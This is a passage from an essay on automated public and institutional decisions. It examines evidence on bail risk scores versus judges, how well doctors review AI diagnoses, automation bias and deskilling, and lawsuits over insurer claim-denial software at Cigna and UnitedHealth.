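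AI might also lighten the burden, since an assistant could draft Dunn's appeal in a minute. But it could do the same for everyone else, and an office with a hundred thousand new appeals would be tempted to let software answer them.

### Analog privilege

If people get human attention only by asking for it, those with money and connections will probably get more of it. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque (2024) defines the term as the "unearned ability to bypass AI" and get personal treatment from people. For example, predictive software may flag poor families for possible child mistreatment because they use publicly funded mental health services, while richer families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never appear in the data. On social media, prominent users get human review while software takes down ordinary people's harmless posts.

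Lévesque doesn't think avoiding AI is always an advantage. The powerful are the ones who can join a system when it is useful, such as a fast lane at the border, and leave it when it is harmful. So if Dunn's software is more accurate than the officials, an applicant who pays a lawyer to get her a human decision may be paying for a worse one. She may still want it if her claim is weak and she thinks an official will be easier to persuade.

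This objection is stronger against a right to opt out than against a right to contest, because an office can choose which decisions to review without waiting for an appeal. It could, for example, have an official check every refusal that would leave someone unable to pay rent. Opting out also weakens governance, because legislators who opt out with their families have less reason to find out how the software treats everyone else.

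### Too late to appeal

Dunn could lose her flat before she wins her appeal. In *Goldberg*, the court required a hearing before the city stopped anyone's welfare payments, because people might have nothing to live on while they waited. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. An office could go further and pay new applicants like Dunn until their appeals are over, much as a card customer can withhold a disputed sum until the dispute is settled. The office would lose some money on applicants who turned out to be able to work.

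Nobody can hold the last intensive-care bed open in this way. Colin's family could have objected to Alder Hospital's policy before he fell ill, and they can sue after he dies, but neither gives him a hearing while the bed is still free. For decisions like this, the public has to exercise nearly all of its power beforehand, through arguments over the policy, tests of the software and limits on its use.

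That may be enough for a family who accepts the policy and only wants the hospital to follow it, but not if Colin's daughter knows something missing from his file. She needs someone to listen before the bed goes to Amir. That is a reason to involve a doctor in the decision again, even if the case for a general right to a human decision has failed. The reason would be weaker if she could give the software the missing information and it could change its ranking in response.

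## Whether algorithms decide better than judges at bail hearings

The case for giving a decision to whichever is more accurate, a person or a machine, depends on how often each is wrong. Some of the most careful research on this question looks at bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. That decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will return to court and commit no crimes in the meantime.

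PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one for an alleged assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted him to pay $300 in cash before his release. The defence wanted a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The court official called it "a close call" and ordered the signature bond, following a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment.

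### What a risk score predicts

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do something unwanted if nobody intervenes. Dozens of US jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Its nine factors are the defendant's age and eight facts about charges and criminal history. It doesn't use race or gender.

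The points are public. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists those for missing court and for a new crime.

| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier conviction for a misdemeanour or a felony | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for both (instead of the row above) | 1 | 2 |
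| One or two earlier violent convictions (three or more) | 0 | 1 (2) |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 0 | 2 |
| Missed court once in the past two years (twice or more) | 2 (4) | 1 (2) |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed court once last year. The PSA gives him 4 points for the risk of missing court and 7 for the risk of a new crime, which it converts to scores of 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. In Dane County, a separate set of rules recommended a signature bond for a case like his if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise, so they would recommend cash bail for him. If he were 23, he would have two fewer points for the risk of a new crime, and the recommendation would be a signature bond.

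His lawyer could check this sum in a minute and challenge any mistake in it. COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, is much harder to check. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) think this comparison overstates how well people predict, because the workers found out after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback.

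Pretrial risk assessment tools are not very accurate. According to a review of six tools cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when comparing a released defendant who got into trouble with one who didn't, the tools would rank the first as riskier between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

### Missing outcomes and other aims

Courts never see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge jails 40 of them because of something she notices in the courtroom. If 12 of the 60 she releases miss court, software that uses only the records will estimate a 20 percent risk for all 100. But if half of the other 40 would also have missed court, the true risk is 32 percent, and releasing everyone with that record would lead to more missed court dates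 than the software predicted.

Judges may also have aims that the software wasn't designed for. One judge might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, while another might release a mother because nobody else can look after her children. If researchers score both judges only on missed court dates, they will count some deliberate choices as mistakes.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) reduced both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied judges who may legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which leaves less room for other aims. They also used the fact that similar cases went more or less at random to judges of differing leniency.

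Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved after release, so they can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 got into trouble, it chose better than the strict judge. Nobody knows how the 10 people the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, so the researchers tried different assumptions about them.

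In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, but every category fell, including violent crime. The algorithm could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those at 48 percent. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so a high-risk person accused of something minor had a good chance of being released. Inconsistency also made their decisions worse, since a model trained only to imitate those decisions did better than the judges.

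The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Handing only the decisions where judges made such mistakes to an algorithm improved outcomes. Whether to hand over all decisions depended on how one weighed crime against jail.

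### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the PSA in a working court in Dane County. From 2017 to 2019, court employees calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

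*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, all of which came before one judge.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and score both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score chose a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
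| Total | 943 | 948 |

When the recommendation was hidden from the judge, the judge's decision matched it in 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9 percent. The match rate was 75.5 percent, or 716 of 948 cases, when the judge could see it. Just over 25 percent of defendants got cash bail in both groups, so seeing the recommendation mainly changed which people had to pay.

The researchers found that the score made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved without it, and a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then missed court or committed a crime. Because of the selective labels problem, they couldn't calculate the judge's error rate, but randomisation let them calculate how much the score changed it. Both groups contained about the same proportion of people who would misbehave on a signature bond.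 If fewer people in one group misbehaved after getting one, the judge must have set cash bail for more of the risky people in that group, even though nobody can tell which people they were.

The study also estimated limits on how well the score would have done alone. The score recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent. Following the score would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white defendants, and it did not clearly make up for this by catching more of the people who would have misbehaved.

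Whether the judge or the score decides better depends on how one weighs the errors. The judge did better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to prevent a missed court date. For violent crime, the judge did better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to prevent the crime. Many people would say a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as unnecessary bail, and the data don't show which decider is better under that weighting. But the researchers found no weighting at which the score was clearly better.

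*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results to the county. New crimes followed in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did a poor job of distinguishing between defendants in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. They also suspect that cash bail itself has little effect. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfectly accurate score could hardly have helped, because the judge's decision made no difference to how the other 95 percent behaved.

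### The same score in Utah

A larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, had almost the opposite pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges there were usually harsher than the PSA. In 53 percent of cases without the score and 46 percent of cases with it, the judge required cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release. Handing the decision to the PSA would therefore have meant more cash bail in Dane County and far less in Utah.

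Utah's judges made these decisions from paper files, without first hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Although a person decided every case, nothing like the exchange of reasons that Tasioulas values took place. A defendant who wants a hearing would have as much reason to complain in Utah as if a machine had set the bail.

Imai and colleagues also argue that courts need to know more than a defendant's risk. Suppose two people each have a 60 percent chance of committing a crime if the judge releases them without bail. Cash bail would cut one person's risk to 20 percent and leave the other's at 60. The court has a good reason to require bail only for the first person, but both would get the same risk score. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for what happens under each possible decision and let a court weigh the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily. They have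 worked out how to evaluate decisions this way but haven't yet built such a score for judges to use.

### Which judges override well

Judges often depart from the algorithm's risk score even when they can see it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether these departures helped in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look unskilled just for being lenient. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

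Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. But the remaining 10 percent of judges, about six people in a study of only 62, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The best judges resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

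The results of those six judges give some support to human control, because they show that a person and an algorithm can do better together than the algorithm alone. But the study is a reason not to give every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm. A court could track the results of overrides and require judges with a poor record to get a colleague's agreement before overriding it.

Virginia has used a risk tool in sentencing since 2003 to identify lower-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, judges often disregarded the tool and its influence faded over time. If judges had always followed it, fewer people would have gone to prison, for shorter terms, and slightly more would have reoffended, which is roughly what the legislature had wanted. This supports Coglianese's worry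 that officials won't reliably carry out a legislature's aims, although judges may have good reasons unrelated to risk for departing from the tool's advice. Departures in the study also tended to mean longer sentences for black defendants, and it is harder to think of a good reason for that.

Judges do sometimes rely on recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that advice to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions in Kentucky by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. A recommendation may reduce the blame a judge faces if a released defendant commits a crime, because the judge can point to it. Elections also seem to affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk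 defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Laboratory studies also suggest that people make poor use of good advice. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than people who didn't, but clearly less accurate than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

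### Why the results differ

Better software may not explain why Kleinberg and his co-authors got different results. Their algorithm builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, while the PSA adds up a few whole numbers. But the tool in the mid-Atlantic city is also a simple points system, and Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct about as well as an algorithm of Kleinberg's type. It may have helped that the city built the tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, whereas the PSA uses the same weights everywhere.

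The simulation and Dane County also involved different decisions. In the simulation, the choice was between release and jail. People in jail can't miss court or commit crimes outside, so jailing the right people directly prevents crime. In Dane County, the choice was between release on a signature and requiring a cash payment, and some defendants paid and went home.

In the simulation, the algorithm's choices also took effect automatically, whereas the judge in Dane County could ignore the score and often did. An algorithm that performs well in a simulation can therefore make no difference in court if judges ignore it.

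Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They can't tell whether better technology would change this, because courts have hardly tried it. The only advanced machine-learning tool they found in real use advised Pennsylvania's parole board. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* credits that tool with reducing both violent and non-violent crime.

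A court can't assume that a tool will decide better than its judges just because another algorithm beat other judges in a simulation. The accuracy argument is strongest for a tool tested on local defendants. Dane County tested its tool, the PSA, as Green thinks every agency should, and learned that it wasn't delivering the improvements the county had hoped for.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had a language model decide the Dane County cases. It was harsher than the judge and less accurate, with many more false positives. But the model was Llama 3, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. It was also given little more than the information behind the PSA, so it couldn't do things language models are good at, such as reading the police officer's account of the arrest. Researchers wouldn't need a new trial to test a current model, because the study's method works for any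 system that can produce a decision for each of the old cases.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Huq warned that unequal errors have no simple solution. Suppose, for example, that a score labels some people in each of two groups as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit a crime if released | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 30 | 12 |
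| Would not commit a crime, but labelled high-risk | 20 | 8 |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people with the label would commit a crime, so the label means the same thing in both. The score also catches 60 percent of future offenders in each group. But among people who would not commit a crime, it wrongly labels 20 out of 50 in group A and 8 out of 80 in group B, which makes the rate four times as high in group A.

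When two groups offend at different rates, an imperfect risk score can't have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value for both. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score was largely about this. Critics pointed to the higher rate of false positives among black defendants, while its developer replied that a high score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants.

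Judges face the same conflict, though it is harder to see in their decisions. The rates may also be misleading, because courts usually measure crime by arrests. If police watch group A more closely, some of the difference between the groups' rates comes from policing. Greater accuracy cannot settle which kind of equality a county should prefer, so people who want public control over algorithms have good reason to leave that choice to a council or legislature.

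### A more informative trial

A better trial would include many judges, since the one judge in the Dane County trial might have been among the skilled tenth or the unskilled majority. It would also need to vary how often each judge sees the score, because a judge who gets it every day may learn to trust it or stop reading it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) divides the Dane County cases among simulated judges to study how such design choices can change the effect a trial measures.

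The trial should also let the algorithm decide some cases, ideally using a model trained on local records. A court might reasonably refuse to let software jail anyone, but it could let software release people. For a random half of the defendants with low scores, the software would order release without a judge. The other half would go before a judge as usual. Researchers could then learn how people behave after release when a judge would have jailed them, which they can't learn from ordinary court records.

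Researchers testing bail algorithms against judges should record lost jobs and homes as well as crimes and missed court dates, because those losses are much of the harm done by unnecessary detention. They could also ask defendants beforehand whether they would rather have a judge or the software decide, and how much extra risk of jail they would accept to get their choice. The answers would give some idea of how much defendants value a human decision, though they wouldn't settle whether a court owes anyone one.

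## Whether human reviewers correct the machine in medicine and insurance

Most safeguards on automated decisions assume that a person who checks a machine will improve its decisions. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm did not improve its decisions. But medicine is a fairer test of the assumption, because a doctor who checks a diagnosis has trained for years to make that judgement.

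### When a check helps

Suppose a machine gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 40 percent of the errors, or 20 cases. She also overturns 3 percent of the machine's 950 correct answers, which creates 28 or 29 new errors. With the 30 errors she missed, the total is about 58, compared with 50 if no one had reviewed the machine's answers.

The reviewer leaves 97 percent of the correct answers alone, so she isn't obviously bad at her job. But correct answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a low rate of needless overrides introduces many errors.

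Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. The check reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

When the machine's error rate, *e*, is 5 percent, the reviewer reduces total errors only if she corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which she spoils correct ones. Her ratio is about 13. If she spoiled 2 percent of correct answers instead of 3, she would remove 20 errors and add 19 per 1,000 cases, a gain that would hardly justify her salary. If the machine's error rate fell to 1 percent, she would need a ratio of more than 99. A software upgrade can therefore make a previously helpful reviewer harmful, even if she performs as well as before.

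Some errors are worse than others, though. If the 1,000 decisions are all refusals by a health insurer, the reviewer's 20 corrections get people treatment they were due, and her 28 or 29 mistakes make the insurer pay for treatment the policy didn't cover. Her check does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Many people would say it is, which is a reason to have people check refusals even where they would add more errors than they correct.

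### Doctors with and without AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

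Combining people with an AI worked well when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. This complicates human oversight, because an office has most reason to automate the tasks that the machine does better than people.

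Few of those experiments involved language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one from late 2023, in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, using a prompt the researchers had carefully refined. Its task was easier than that of a doctor on a ward, because clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings.

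Another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on how to manage a patient's care. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, but doctors using it took about two minutes longer on each case.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the now outdated GPT-4, with 101 US generalists. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some doctors barely used the AI, and those who used it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case.

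The doctors also left out much of GPT-5.4's good advice. If they had added everything it recommended in the chat to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's. So the doctors knew things the AI had missed. However, the scoring may exaggerate the gap, because it penalised doctors for not writing down follow-up and counselling that they might have considered someone else's job.

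The AI systems were not safe enough to follow blindly either. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, mostly because it left something out. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

### Doctors as reviewers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, along with its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

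But the published counts also make it possible to treat the doctors as reviewers of CORA, and then the result looks different.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time. The doctors avoided about a third of its errors but were wrong in about 10 percent of the cases where it was right. To be more accurate than CORA alone, they would have needed to correct its errors at more than seven times the rate at which they got wrong the cases it got right, but they did so at about three times that rate. An office would have made 128 mistakes by letting the doctors decide, compared with 92 by issuing CORA's answers unchanged.

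This result doesn't show that a clinic should do without doctors. The questions were multiple choice, and the model may have seen some of them in training because they came from public collections. A version of CORA built on the same family of models scored only 62 percent on open-ended questions written from newer case reports, and nobody tested the doctors on those questions.

Results from real clinics are scarcer and less dramatic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya that randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers a language model inside the patient record system. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 percent of those whose officers did not. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could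 have been due to chance. Treatment failed so rarely that even a useful model could have reduced failures only slightly.

The newest pooled results resemble the earlier ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 420 papers on generative AI and found people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits were small, so some individual figures may be wrong. Almost none of the studies overlap with those in the 2024 analysis, so it is harder to attribute the earlier result to primitive software.

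Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That association might have other causes, but it is plausible. If software reads a scan, having a doctor reread it mostly adds another chance of error, while having the doctor examine the patient adds new information.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a false alarm without checking it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recounts that professional pilots did both in flight simulators, even when the information that would have exposed the error was in front of them.

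*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested classifications that supposedly came from a new AI product but in fact did not. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 among the very experienced. Real tools may be wrong much less often, which would give radiologists fewer bad suggestions to follow but also less reason to stay alert.

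Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the patients. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent, while the others scored 84.9 percent. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial couldn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

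Even checking the sources can backfire. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if one did. The samples are small, but the result is worrying because a conscientious reviewer would read the citations.

Better software can also make people lazier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters who knew their AI was poorer.

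Doctors don't always copy the machine's output, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Researchers couldn't tell from the specialists' notes which specialists had received the chatbot's report. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would have been the same if the specialists had never read the report.

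### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In the CORA study, when doctors started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one, they switched to it only 64 percent of the time. Doctors lost 17 correct answers by accepting CORA's answer when it was wrong, and missed 61 by not accepting it when it was right. A stern warning about automation bias might have made things worse in that study, because it could have saved at most 17 correct answers and might have led doctors to reject more of CORA's correct ones.

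*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to help doctors judge when to doubt AI advice. It gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that was wrong on three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, and a traffic light showing how far to trust its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Three other AI models chose the colours, so the doctors' better judgement was partly due to machines having already checked the advice.

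The reviewer may not have to be a person. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another. The results improved when a strong model made the final decision, and a mixture of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work. If fewer errors were the only aim, a hospital might do best to pay for a second model and leave the doctor to deal with patients.

### Losing the skill to check

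In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work. Meanwhile the operator gets less practice at the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write more bluntly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop reading them.

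The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. In late 2021 they introduced AI that points out suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

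A fall of six points in three months is alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was not a randomised trial. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods. The centres also became much busier after the AI arrived, so tired doctors might have missed more. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only got into the habit of waiting for the software's prompts, which they might quickly drop.

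The study didn't test how well doctors check the AI's suggestions either. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas by herself will presumably notice fewer of those that the AI misses. Her *c* would then fall over the same years as the machine's *e*, and both changes make her check less useful. The obvious remedy is regular practice without the machine, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. But some patients would then get the less accurate decider so that other people would be safer later.

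### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. A doctor then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

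That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna disputed the story, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. The company also said that nobody went without care because of PxDx, since it was used only after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment.

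Quick denials can reasonably be defended when the policy really excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, because a doctor learns nothing by studying the file for ten minutes. But in that case the doctor's signature isn't a check on the decision, and the insurer shouldn't present it as one. If medical need depends on something in the file, 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to find it.

Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. The judge did not rule on whether Cigna had broken the law.

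### The suit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company. One was Gene Lokken, 91, who had broken his leg and ankle. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to overrule patients' doctors and cut off care they still needed.

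UnitedHealth says that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says that its physicians decide according to Medicare's rules. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted. If that is right, staff could depart from the prediction but would miss their targets if they did so often.

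The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90 percent of the denials they appealed were overturned. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can infer very little about the other 9,980 denials from those 20, and the figures don't support the common claim by commentators that the tool is wrong 90 percent of the time. The reversals do suggest that whoever reviewed those cases before the denials went out was not catching obvious mistakes.

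In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could therefore examine whether the company had kept its word, but the judge did not decide that question.

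### Rules that a clinician must decide

American rules already require a clinician to take part in many such decisions. Before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional has to review the refusal. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to assist, but have to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer can't end a patient's nursing care only because software predicted that she would be well by now. A California law that took effect in January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny or delay care on medical grounds, and requires any software to take account of the patient's history.

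The requirement about the patient's own circumstances probably helps patients more than the one about who signs, since Cigna's doctors were already signing. A patient could go to court and prove, for example, that nobody opened her file. But an insurer could obey these rules with reviewers who read every file and hardly ever catch a mistake, because the rules don't cover how often reviewers are right.

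### What makes a review effective

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists what a reviewer needs. The reviewer must be able to step in, have the information to judge the case, be free to overrule the machine, and want to do the job properly.

Insurers may find the last condition the hardest to meet. The paper describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer whose employer saves money with each refusal may agree with the software even without automation bias.

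Reviewers also need time, but extra minutes don't help much if they spread them evenly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with experience in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake that the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline marks. An insurer's reviewers could likewise spend little time on claims that any doctor would refuse and half an hour on an unusual one.

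The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The EDPS suggests having her record her own judgement before she sees the machine's, as some radiologists do. This probably helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the doctors in the CORA study did the same and still abandoned correct answers. Giving her facts the machine never had may help more, for example by having her phone the nurse who is looking after the patient.

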